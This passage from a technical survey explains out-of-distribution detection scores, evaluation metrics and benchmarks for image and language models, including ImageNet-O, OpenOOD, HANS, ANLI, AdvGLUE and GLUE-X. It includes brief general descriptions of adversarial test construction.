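ODIN slightly changes each picture to raise the classifier's confidence in its answer, the reverse of a typical adversarial attack. This tends to raise the scores of familiar pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them. ODIN then flags a picture as unfamiliar if its final score is below a threshold.

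The energy score skips the softmax and combines the raw numbers directly:

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The energy is −12.02 for the dog and −7.00 for the bicycle, and higher values mean less familiar. The logarithm of the confidence equals $z_{\max}+E(x)$. Familiar inputs tend to have a high $z_{\max}$ and a low energy, so the two partly cancel and the softmax loses information about the size of the raw numbers. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) illustrates this with two real pictures. The familiar one has a confidence of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while the unfamiliar one, a photo of a house number, has a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. However, both scores rank this pair correctly, and the usual measures of detection depend largely on rank.

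The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features, the numbers in its second-to-last layer. One computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class on the training pictures, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary around those averages. The anomaly score of a new picture with features *e(x)* is its distance to the nearest class average:

$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)\,\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}$$

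The matrix adjusts for how much a feature normally varies. A deviation of 4 adds 16 to the distance if the feature normally varies by 1, but only 1 if it normally varies by 4.

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced Outlier Exposure, which changes the training instead of the score. The network trains on its ordinary task and also on a set of outliers, pictures from outside the known classes. For the outliers, the loss is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, giving each 10% produces a loss of 2.30, and putting 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others produces 4.15. A weight λ sets how much this second loss counts. After training, the maximum softmax score is used to detect outliers as usual. The outliers used for training must be disjoint from those in the test, because otherwise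 the test would only measure whether the network recognizes outliers it was trained on.

### Measuring the separation

A detector flags every input whose score is above some threshold, and a lower threshold catches more anomalies but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random anomaly has a higher anomaly score than a random familiar input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, if three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two anomalies score 0.3 and 0.7, the anomaly has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

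AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also depends on the mix of inputs. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies, and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector flags. In the example, precision is 100% at the threshold that catches the first anomaly and two thirds at the one that catches both, so the AUPR is their average, 83%. If the test had ten copies of each familiar picture, the AUROC would still be 83%. But catching the second anomaly would require flagging ten familiar pictures too, so precision there would fall to 2 in 12 and the AUPR to 58%. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR equal to the share of anomalies in the test.

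Hendrycks and Gimpel also used confidence to find the handwritten digits that a network misclassified. The AUROC was 97%, but the AUPR was only 48%, because errors made up just 1.7% of the digits. In their tests of unfamiliar inputs, the baseline separated CIFAR-10 from scene photographs with an AUROC of 95%, and handwritten digits from typeface characters with an AUROC of 85%. Their rough AUROC scale, which they called debatable, rates 90% or more as excellent and 60% to 70% as poor.

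FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, is measured at a single threshold, and researchers define it in two ways. If anomalies count as positive, it is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalies. If familiar inputs count as positive, it is the share of anomalies that the detector misses when it lets 95% of familiar inputs through. The two values can differ greatly for the same detector. For example, if the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of anomalies follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, the FPR95 is 90% by the first definition and 43% by the second.

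An FPR95 is also a poor guide to how useful the alarms are when anomalies are rare. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 ImageNet models with scores such as the maximum softmax and the energy. By the second definition, the average FPR95 was over 60%. Take a detector that lets 95% of familiar pictures through and catches 40% of the anomalies. In a test with 2,000 anomalies and 10,000 familiar pictures, it flags 800 anomalies and 500 familiar pictures, so 62% of its alarms are real. Among a million pictures of which 1,000 are anomalies, it flags 400 anomalies and 49,950 familiar pictures, so about one alarm in 126 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to catch the same 400 anomalies while flagging at most about one familiar picture in 2,500. The usual measures give almost no information about detection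 at such a strict threshold.

### ImageNet-O

Hendrycks and colleagues designed ImageNet-O, the companion of ImageNet-A, to contain anomalies that differ from ImageNet pictures only in class. They started with ImageNet-22K, which the ImageNet project had collected in the same way as the standard dataset, and removed the 1,000 standard classes. They then applied adversarial filtration to a detector, keeping only pictures that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a standard class, and picked clear examples by hand. The final dataset has 2,000 pictures.

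ImageNet-O tests whether a detector can separate 2,000 anomalous pictures from 10,000 familiar ones, which are the validation pictures for 200 ImageNet classes, at 50 per class. Anomalies make up one sixth of the pictures, so a detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of 16.67%. If there were only 2,000 familiar pictures, guessing would score 50%, so an ImageNet-O score is hard to interpret without knowing the chance level.

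ResNet-50 scored 16.2% with the maximum softmax score, slightly worse than guessing. A detector that ranked every anomaly as more familiar than every ImageNet picture would get about 9%, so ResNet-50's scores carried almost no information about which pictures were anomalies. Its low score was expected because the filter had selected pictures that fool a ResNet-50, but DenseNet-121, which the filter didn't use, got 16.1%.

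| Change | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, for comparison | 16.2% |
| Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scenes | 14.9% |
| Deeper network (ResNet-152) | 18.0% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 21.9% |
| ResNet-152 with Res2Net v1b blocks | 23.9% |
| Vision transformer (DeiT-base) | 24.8% |

Larger networks and newer designs helped, as they had on ImageNet-A, but every score was still far from 100%. The gain from training on ImageNet-21K is doubtful because it overlaps with ImageNet-O. Data augmentation hardly helped, and neither did other detection methods. Adding a separate output trained to estimate confidence lowered the ResNet-50's score to 14.3%, and using the largest raw output (logit) instead of the largest probability was slightly worse on average across more than ten models.

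Hendrycks and colleagues left out Outlier Exposure, whose creators had been unable to get it to work on full-size ImageNet images. They also left out ODIN, because of how its settings were chosen.

### Tuning on the test anomalies

ODIN needs a temperature and a step size ε. According to *Generalized ODIN* (2020), the original method tried 21 values of ε on an equal mix of familiar and unfamiliar images, separately for each unfamiliar dataset, so each test had its own ε. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) likewise chose ODIN's temperature, from values up to 1,000, by comparing detection error on a validation set. But people who deploy a detector don't know which anomalies will turn up, so they can't tune it on them. *Generalized ODIN* chooses ε without any unfamiliar data.

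*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept the tuning but used separate anomalies for it. This shared benchmark and code library runs about 40 methods under the same rules. Its tuning anomalies have no classes in common with the test anomalies. For ImageNet, for example, they are 1,763 pictures held out from the OpenImage-O collection. Under these rules, ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 82.9% against the harder group of anomalies, compared with 88.0% for the plain baseline it was meant to improve. We can't attribute the whole result to the tuning, because the networks and datasets had changed too. The tuning and test data also aren't fully separate. OpenImage-O supplies one of the ImageNet test sets, so the tuning pictures still come from a source that a real user wouldn't have.

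The first version of OpenOOD, from 2022, had a similar fault. Zhang and colleagues report that the outlier classes it provided for training overlapped with the test classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification.

### Anomalies that are too easy

A digit from a handwriting dataset differs from a CIFAR-10 photograph in color, contrast and background as well as in class. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (Ahmed and Courville, 2019) pointed out that simple image statistics are enough to tell noise, numbers or scenes apart from the in-distribution images. A detector can therefore score well without recognizing the objects in a picture. Zhang and colleagues excluded two of the test sets used in the ODIN paper, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial.

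OpenOOD divides its test anomalies into near-OOD and far-OOD groups. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other small pictures of objects, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Most datasets in earlier papers would belong to the far group. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the baseline's AUROC was 76.0% on the near group and 85.2% on the far group. ASH, which simplifies the network's internal activations before scoring, beat the baseline by about two points on the near group (78.2%) and more than ten on the far group (95.7%).

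The near and far labels need some caution. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the groups depend on what the pictures show. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues instead grouped its test sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors' lower scores on ImageNet's near group therefore follow from how the groups were chosen. On CIFAR-100, where the groups are based on content, the baseline did better on the near group (80.3%) than on the far one (77.8%).

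Ahmed and Courville also argued that detection makes sense only in a stated context, because the context determines which differences matter. An engineer may consider a change of camera irrelevant or a reason to stop, and a test set cannot show which it should be.

### Known classes in the unfamiliar set

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, counted how many of 400 random pictures from each of the common test sets for ImageNet showed an object from one of the 1,000 classes.

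| Test set | Share of pictures that show an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class called "hay". The rest is incidental. Pictures of table knives often include a plate, and the "striped" pictures in Textures often show zebras, and both plates and zebras are ImageNet classes. (ImageNet-O counts only 200 classes as familiar, so some of its 20.2% may be proper anomalies under its own rules.)

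This contamination penalizes better classifiers. One picture shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognized the oranges, and the test counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the test counted that as a success.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the contaminated pictures and compared two detectors on a vision transformer by the share of supposed anomalies that each failed to flag. On Species, this rate fell by 25.6 points for the baseline and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis detector, so the contamination had also hidden part of the difference between them. More than 85% of a strong current detector's apparent mistakes on Species were pictures with known objects.

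Their replacement, NINCO, has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. The three researchers inspected every picture and discarded any that showed, or might have shown, even part of a known object. They found that many detectors had trouble consistently beating the maximum softmax baseline on it. Many detectors, including some that did well on natural pictures, also failed on simple synthetic images like those a faulty camera might produce.

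OpenOOD v1.5's near-OOD group for ImageNet consists of NINCO and SSB-hard. If 41.6% of SSB-hard pictures show known objects, a perfect detector would rank them like any other familiar picture, and its AUROC on that set would be about 0.584 × 100 + 0.416 × 50, or 79%. Even with 100% on NINCO, its average near-OOD score could hardly exceed 90%. This estimate assumes that OpenOOD's copy of SSB-hard, which has 980 of the original 1,000 classes, is as contaminated as the one Bitterwolf and colleagues sampled. Contamination in the test set may therefore explain part of the low near-OOD scores.

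### Rankings under a common benchmark

Before OpenOOD, researchers chose their own datasets for testing. Zhang and colleagues charted the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Running the methods on the same data shows how much these choices matter. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. KNN (nearest neighbors) scores an image by its distance from the closest training images in the network's feature space.

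| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| ODIN | 82.9 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 89.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| KNN | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | – | – |

Among methods that leave the trained network unchanged, KNN was best at detecting near anomalies on CIFAR-10, while ASH scored 13 points below the baseline. On ImageNet, ASH was best and KNN scored five points below the baseline, but ASH lost much of its advantage on vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best everywhere. Small gaps on ImageNet mean little because the results come from single runs. On its near anomalies, for example, the baseline and the energy score differ by only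 a tenth of a point.

Outlier Exposure has the best CIFAR-10 scores in the table, but it helps mainly when its training outliers resemble the test anomalies. On CIFAR-100, it raised the near-OOD score from 80.3% to 88.3%, and its training outliers closely resembled one of the two near-OOD test sets. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, it did slightly worse than the baseline on far anomalies.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version, called full-spectrum detection. It adds corrupted pictures from ImageNet-C, renditions from ImageNet-R and new photographs from ImageNetV2 to the familiar images, because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a dog. On the near group, the baseline's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. The detectors were thus partly responding to blur and style, which a good classifier should tolerate. AugMix, the augmentation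 method designed for ImageNet-C, helped. Combined with a detector called SHE, it reached 69.7%, the best result on the near group.

Pretraining also helped. In every detection test, a simple classifier on the features of DINOv2, a large model trained without human labels, beat a network of the same design trained on ImageNet. CLIP did much better on far anomalies but had mixed results on near ones.

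### Do the methods answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that better test sets and scores can't solve the main problem. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have some of the features that indicate "dog", the classifier may label it a dog with high confidence. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and distance in the features measures how unusual a picture's features are. Neither measures whether the picture came from a different source, which is what the detector's user wants to know.

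Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then gave it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Confidence scores also failed, because confidence can be low on familiar images. Many ordinary ImageNet pictures contain several objects, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. When the researchers used confidence to separate only these pictures from ImageNet-OOD, a set of unfamiliar classes, the AUROC was about 60%.

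Another experiment tested how much of the failure a better score could fix by training a simple linear classifier, called an oracle, on features from pictures labeled as familiar or unfamiliar. Even the oracle made mistakes, with an error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD using features from the largest DINOv2 model. A second test gave the Mahalanobis detector only the feature directions that best separated a particular unfamiliar dataset from the familiar pictures. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting textures and plants. The network's features therefore often contain the information needed to detect anomalies, but finding it requires knowing the anomalies in advance.

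Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues call the oracle's errors irreducible for any method based on features, but the oracle is linear, and a more flexible classifier might separate the same features better. They also report that all confidence-based methods did about as well as chance on the "striped" class of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that this class often shows zebras, so a classifier should be confident on those images.

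The usual remedies also have limits. One is to train the classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It could flag bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. Another remedy, Outlier Exposure, improved detection on most test sets but lowered accuracy on pictures with covariate shift by over 10%, because it trains a network to make less confident predictions on unusual pictures in general. Improving OOD detection can therefore reduce OOD generalization.

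A generative model learns how probable each input is under the familiar distribution, so it doesn't depend on class labels, but it still lacks part of what is needed to identify anomalies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is an anomaly depends on the ratio *p(x|OOD)/p(x)*, and the model supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. Familiar inputs have mean 0, anomalies have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. An accurate model of the familiar inputs rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although 2 is far more likely to be an anomaly, and its AUROC is about 86%. A bad model that places the familiar mean far below 0 rates larger numbers as more unusual, and its AUROC is about 92%.

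Earlier theory offers a partial answer to the objection. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) examined the version of the energy method that trains on outliers, pushing the energy toward a low value $m_{in}$ on familiar inputs and a high value $m_{out}$ on outliers. The paper proves that the best possible network for this objective satisfies

$$-E^*(x)=p(i|x)\cdot(m_{out}-m_{in})-m_{out}$$

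where *p(i|x)* is the probability that *x* came from the familiar data and not from the training outliers. The energy is then just a rescaled answer to the question that Li and colleagues want detectors to ask. But the theorem describes an ideal network, and its answer concerns only the outliers used in training. It moves the difficulty from the score to the choice of outliers.

How much the objection matters therefore depends on how well the developer knows which unusual inputs to expect. A hospital could collect blank scans, scans of the wrong body part and scans from unsupported machines, and train a detector to recognize them. Li and colleagues accept that an extra class can work if its examples represent what the system will meet. They give autonomous driving as a counterexample, because anomalies there are certain to occur and differ each time. The 2021 case for anomaly detection rested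 largely on such events.

Researchers are still refining scores for ordinary classifiers. *TriScore* (October 2026) combines three signals from an already trained network, one of which is a version of the energy score. Classifiers give some classes higher raw numbers than others on every familiar input, so *TriScore* subtracts each class's average before computing the energy. The paper describes energy as stronger than the maximum softmax in many large-scale settings. In OpenOOD's ImageNet results, energy led by about four points on far anomalies, but the two were level on near ones. Because *TriScore* also relies on a classifier trained only to separate the known classes, the objection of Li and colleagues applies to it too.

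## How were robustness and detection tests applied to language models?

ImageNet-C applies automatic filters, such as fog, that leave an image's correct label unchanged. Text has no good equivalent, because a small edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Researchers who wanted to test language models under distribution shift therefore had to write new sentences, pay other people to write them, or borrow text from another source.

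When test text is borrowed from another dataset, it is often unclear whether the topic or the task has changed. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones. A restaurant review changes the topic but can still be labeled positive or negative, while a request to book a table fits neither label. The change in task can also be partial. Some datasets that ask whether one sentence implies another allow three answers and others allow only two, so a classifier trained on one kind and tested on the other is tested on new topics and a slightly different task.

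*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) divides research on text into three areas: misleading patterns in the training data, transfer to new domains, and attacks. It also points to a gap between attack-based tests and realistic ones.

### Four test sets from 2019 to 2021

Three of the best-known test sets use natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models solve it by checking whether the hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. A model that did this would correctly accept that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". But it would also wrongly accept an item from their test set, HANS, in which the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is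 "The doctor paid the actor". In MNLI, the large dataset they used to train their models, 2,158 examples support the word-overlap rule and only 261 contradict it, so training does little to discourage it.

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. The pairs test the rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words, along with two narrower versions of that rule. These rules give the wrong answer for half of the pairs. Four models, including BERT, did well on MNLI's own test set and on the HANS pairs where the rules work. On the other pairs, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object. Adding similar examples to the training set made the failures less severe.

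HANS targets a weakness that its makers had predicted, whereas *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) had people search for weaknesses. Each worker received a short passage and a target answer, then tried to write a hypothesis that fit the answer but that a model would misjudge. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again. Other workers then checked the answer. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the passage, but the model answered that the passage neither supported nor contradicted it.

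The resulting dataset, ANLI, has three rounds, each collected against a stronger model than the last. About 18% of the workers' attempts produced a confirmed error in the first round, and 8% to 9% did in the later ones. Scores depend on the target model, as they do for ImageNet-A. BERT, the target of the first round, got 0% on that round's test set because the set contains only examples it got wrong. RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining data, got 47.6% after the same NLI training. But both models scored lower on the second and third rounds than the 33% expected from guessing. Training on all three rounds raised RoBERTa's accuracy over the whole test set from 31.1% to only 53.7%.

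*Adversarial GLUE*, or AdvGLUE (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), automates much of the search for adversarial examples. It applies 14 attack methods to five tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language tests. Some attacks replace words with synonyms or typos, and others paraphrase a sentence or add irrelevant text. One item asks whether a sentence answers a question about the population of the Dutch Republic. The sentence ends before giving the figure, so the correct answer is no. After an attack added a random web address to the question, all the models used to build the set answered yes. ELECTRA-large, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

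Around 90% of the raw output from the attacks used to build AdvGLUE was unusable because the changes altered the meaning or misled human readers as well, which shows how hard it is to corrupt text cleanly. Wang and colleagues discarded these examples, along with any that fooled one of their source models but not the others. Like ImageNet-A, AdvGLUE therefore consists of examples selected because models failed on them.

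CLINC150 is a detection test for chatbots that sort each request into one of a fixed list of intents, such as transferring money. The chatbot should recognize requests that match none of them. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, collected 22,500 requests for 150 intents and another 1,200 that are out of scope. "Is rice ok after 3 days in the refrigerator" has an intent on the list, and "how are my sports teams doing" doesn't. The same kind of crowd workers wrote both sets in the same style, so a detector can't rely on differences in style. Out-of-scope requests were difficult to write, and only about 69% of those written in response to out-of-scope prompts were really out of scope.

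BERT assigned 96.9% of the in-scope requests to the right intent. It caught 40.3% of out-of-scope requests when trained to treat them as an extra class, and 52.3% with a threshold on its confidence instead. The best result from any system was 66.0%, with 250 out-of-scope training examples. Larson and colleagues considered a missed request worse than a false alarm, because a false alarm only prompts the user to try again.

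### Pretrained transformers in 2020

*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pretrained transformers, such as BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with older models on both generalization and detection. Transformers are networks whose layers relate every word in a text to the others. The researchers tested 13 models on seven datasets. The simplest counted words, and six ran small networks on word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent each word. The other six were pretrained transformers, which the researchers fine-tuned on each task.

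The researchers created shifts by splitting a dataset or by pairing two similar ones. For sentiment analysis, they trained on short expert movie reviews (SST-2) and tested on long reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDb), and vice versa. They also split restaurant reviews by cuisine and Amazon reviews by product. The other tasks were rating how similar two sentences are, answering questions about news articles, and natural language inference (NLI). Each table cell gives the score on familiar text, then on shifted text. The LSTM is an older network that processes a sentence word by word.

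| Task and shift | LSTM | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, IMDb to SST-2 (accuracy) | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Similarity, image captions to video captions (correlation × 100) | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Similarity, headlines to other news sentences (correlation × 100) | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |

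The transformers lost much less accuracy than the LSTM. Several of the other shifts were too mild to distinguish the models. A BERT model trained for natural language inference on telephone conversations scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech. Even the word-counting model usually lost only a few points between cuisines. In the news task, every model trained on *Daily Mail* articles did at least as well on CNN articles, so the two sets of articles probably differ in difficulty.

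Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger language models didn't close the gap between familiar and shifted text, although larger image classifiers had done so. BERT Large and BERT Base both lost 4.3 points from IMDb to SST-2, and BERT Large lost more than BERT Base on the headlines. BERT Large still scored higher on the shifted text in the first two rows of the table. DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, sometimes lost more than the original. Its score on the news questions fell by 10.2 points from CNN to the *Daily Mail*, while BERT Base's fell by 6.6.

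They credited RoBERTa's advantage to its larger and more varied pretraining data. This is plausible, but the comparison between the two models was not controlled. The quantity of text also can't fully explain the transformers' lead, because GloVe, one of the two sets of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT on about 3 billion.

To test detection, Hendrycks and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2 and used the maximum softmax score to separate SST-2 reviews from five other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts, sentences from translation datasets, and NLI pairs. The table gives averages over these five. FPR95 here measures false alarms on ordinary reviews, not missed anomalies.

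| Model | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 54.2 | 88.4 |
| LSTM | 49.3 | 92.2 |
| DistilBERT | 83.1 | 42.5 |
| BERT Base | 88.1 | 33.0 |
| BERT Large | 88.4 | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa | 88.7 | 43.0 |

The older models performed close to chance. On newsgroup posts about subjects such as motorcycles and space, the word-counting model had an AUROC of 17%, which means it was usually more confident about those posts than about movie reviews. The transformers were much better, but BERT Large would still flag almost a third of ordinary reviews. RoBERTa had the best AUROC but a worse FPR95 than either BERT model, so the ranking of the transformers depends on the measure.

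Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, disputed that pretrained transformers are generally more robust. They compared ten models on partly noisy data, and the pretrained transformers were less robust than the older models. Adversarial filtering of the data, which had improved generalization elsewhere, didn't solve the problem because the noise made the filter fail too.

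### The detector depends on the shift

A user of a movie-review classifier is unlikely to feed it sentence pairs from a logic task. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, left out such changes of task for this reason. They split the features of a text into semantic ones, $\phi_s$, which vary with the label, and background ones, $\phi_b$, which don't. In a review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" or "book" is background. For an ideal classifier,

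$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

The background term cancels because it is the same for every label, so the classifier's confidence should indicate new classes but not new topics or styles.

The alternative is to ask how probable the whole text is. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word, on the familiar text and used its perplexity as the anomaly score:

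$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Perplexity is higher for text the model gives lower probabilities, and it responds to both kinds of features. The table compares it with the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier on some of the dataset pairs.

| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Main shift | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, perplexity |
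|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | Semantic | 78.9 | 60.2 |
| Four DBPedia classes | Ten other classes | Semantic | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| SST-2 | Yelp reviews | Background | 57.5 | 98.7 |
| SNLI (from image captions) | MNLI (several genres) | Background | 75.6 | 96.7 |
| MNLI | HANS | Background | 55.0 | 98.3 |
| MNLI | Pairs built on antonyms | Semantic | 55.3 | 4.5 |

Excluding the deliberately difficult sets in the last two rows, perplexity was the better detector on 11 of 12 background shifts and confidence was better on both semantic shifts. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, but simulations gave consistent results, as did a further experiment in which the researchers moved news topics one group at a time from the familiar set to the unfamiliar set.

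A detector that scores well on background shifts isn't always useful. The classifier trained on SST-2 was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of SST-2's own examples, so the perplexity detector almost perfectly identified text that the classifier could handle. Arora and colleagues suggest that adapting a model to such text may be better than detecting it.

Perplexity failed worst on repetitive text. In the antonym pairs, the hypothesis repeats most of the premise, and GPT-2 assigns high probability to repeated phrases, so the unfamiliar pairs scored as more familiar than the ordinary ones. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to evade such a detector. A simple word-count classifier separated most of the pairs almost perfectly, but only after training on labeled examples of the unfamiliar text.

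The choice of detector also depends on the data available. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) groups methods by whether the developer has examples of unfamiliar text, only familiar text with labels, or only familiar text without labels. A developer without labels can use perplexity but not confidence scores.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

Several shifts in the 2020 study hardly lowered accuracy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set out to build a broader test in *GLUE-X*. They kept the training data for eight GLUE tasks and tested on 15 datasets from other sources with matching labels. A model trained on SST-2, for example, was tested on reviews from IMDb, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. For paraphrase recognition, two GLUE datasets served as shifted tests for each other. They also hired people to label samples of the shifted sets after showing them a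 few examples from the original ones.

| | Parameters | GLUE | GLUE-X | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109 million | 82.1 | 64.1 | 18.0 |
| BERT-large | 335 million | 83.3 | 65.8 | 17.5 |
| T5-small | 61 million | 80.4 | 65.4 | 14.9 |
| T5-large | 738 million | 87.7 | 72.8 | 14.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | 13 million | 81.5 | 65.1 | 16.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 334 million | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 |
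| People | – | 87.1 | 80.1 | 7.0 |

ELECTRA-large scored higher than people on the familiar text and lower on the shifted text. People also scored seven points lower on the shifted text, so some of the models' drop probably comes from harder examples or from differences in how each dataset's makers applied the labels. The largest T5 has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest and scores about seven points higher on both tests, which leaves the gap unchanged. This agrees with the 2020 finding on size, though ELECTRA's gap narrowed slightly with size. Yang and colleagues concluded that a model's design and training mattered more than its size.

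Special training methods added little when Yang and colleagues compared them with ordinary fine-tuning of a RoBERTa model on MNLI. Training only a new last layer on top of the frozen network did worse on both familiar and shifted text. Training the last layer first and then the whole network did slightly better. This is thin evidence because it covers one model and one task, but it resembles the results from DomainBed and WILDS, where special methods rarely beat careful ordinary training.

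*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, which covers sentiment, toxic comments, NLI, finding names in text, and answering questions from a passage. Each task has one large training set, such as Amazon reviews for sentiment, and three shifted test sets. According to *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024), large language models that scored higher on BOSS's familiar data also scored higher on its shifted data. Yang and colleagues found the same relation on most GLUE-X tasks, though it reversed on one of the paraphrase datasets. These results largely match what Miller and colleagues found for images.

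### Models trained on the web

Yang and colleagues noted that nobody can properly define a shifted test for a model like ChatGPT, whose developer doesn't disclose its training text. The reviews and sentence pairs in these benchmarks are public, so a large model may have trained on them, though some researchers assume it hasn't. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) lists the assumption that its two test sets are out-of-distribution for the models it evaluates.

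Controlling the training data makes it easier to tell which inputs are new to a model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes training a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of stories that GPT-4 wrote, and then testing it on stories with one typo in some of the words. The original stories should contain no typos, so these inputs are new to the model. The experiment is well controlled, but it uses only a toy model. For larger models, the paper treats unusual styles of language and jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's safety training, as unfamiliar input.

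Other recent work measures whether a model's behavior survives a change in the wording or form of its input. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety and security tests, bases its "OOD robustness" score partly on 9,592 sentences derived from SST-2, some with words such as "do" changed to "doth". Web training data probably includes plenty of Shakespeare, so the score may measure tolerance for odd style more than ability on unfamiliar data. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) treats a set of reference prompts as familiar and changes them. One change gives a multiple-choice math question a fifth option claiming that the first option is correct. Another lengthens a passage from at most 64 words to 128.

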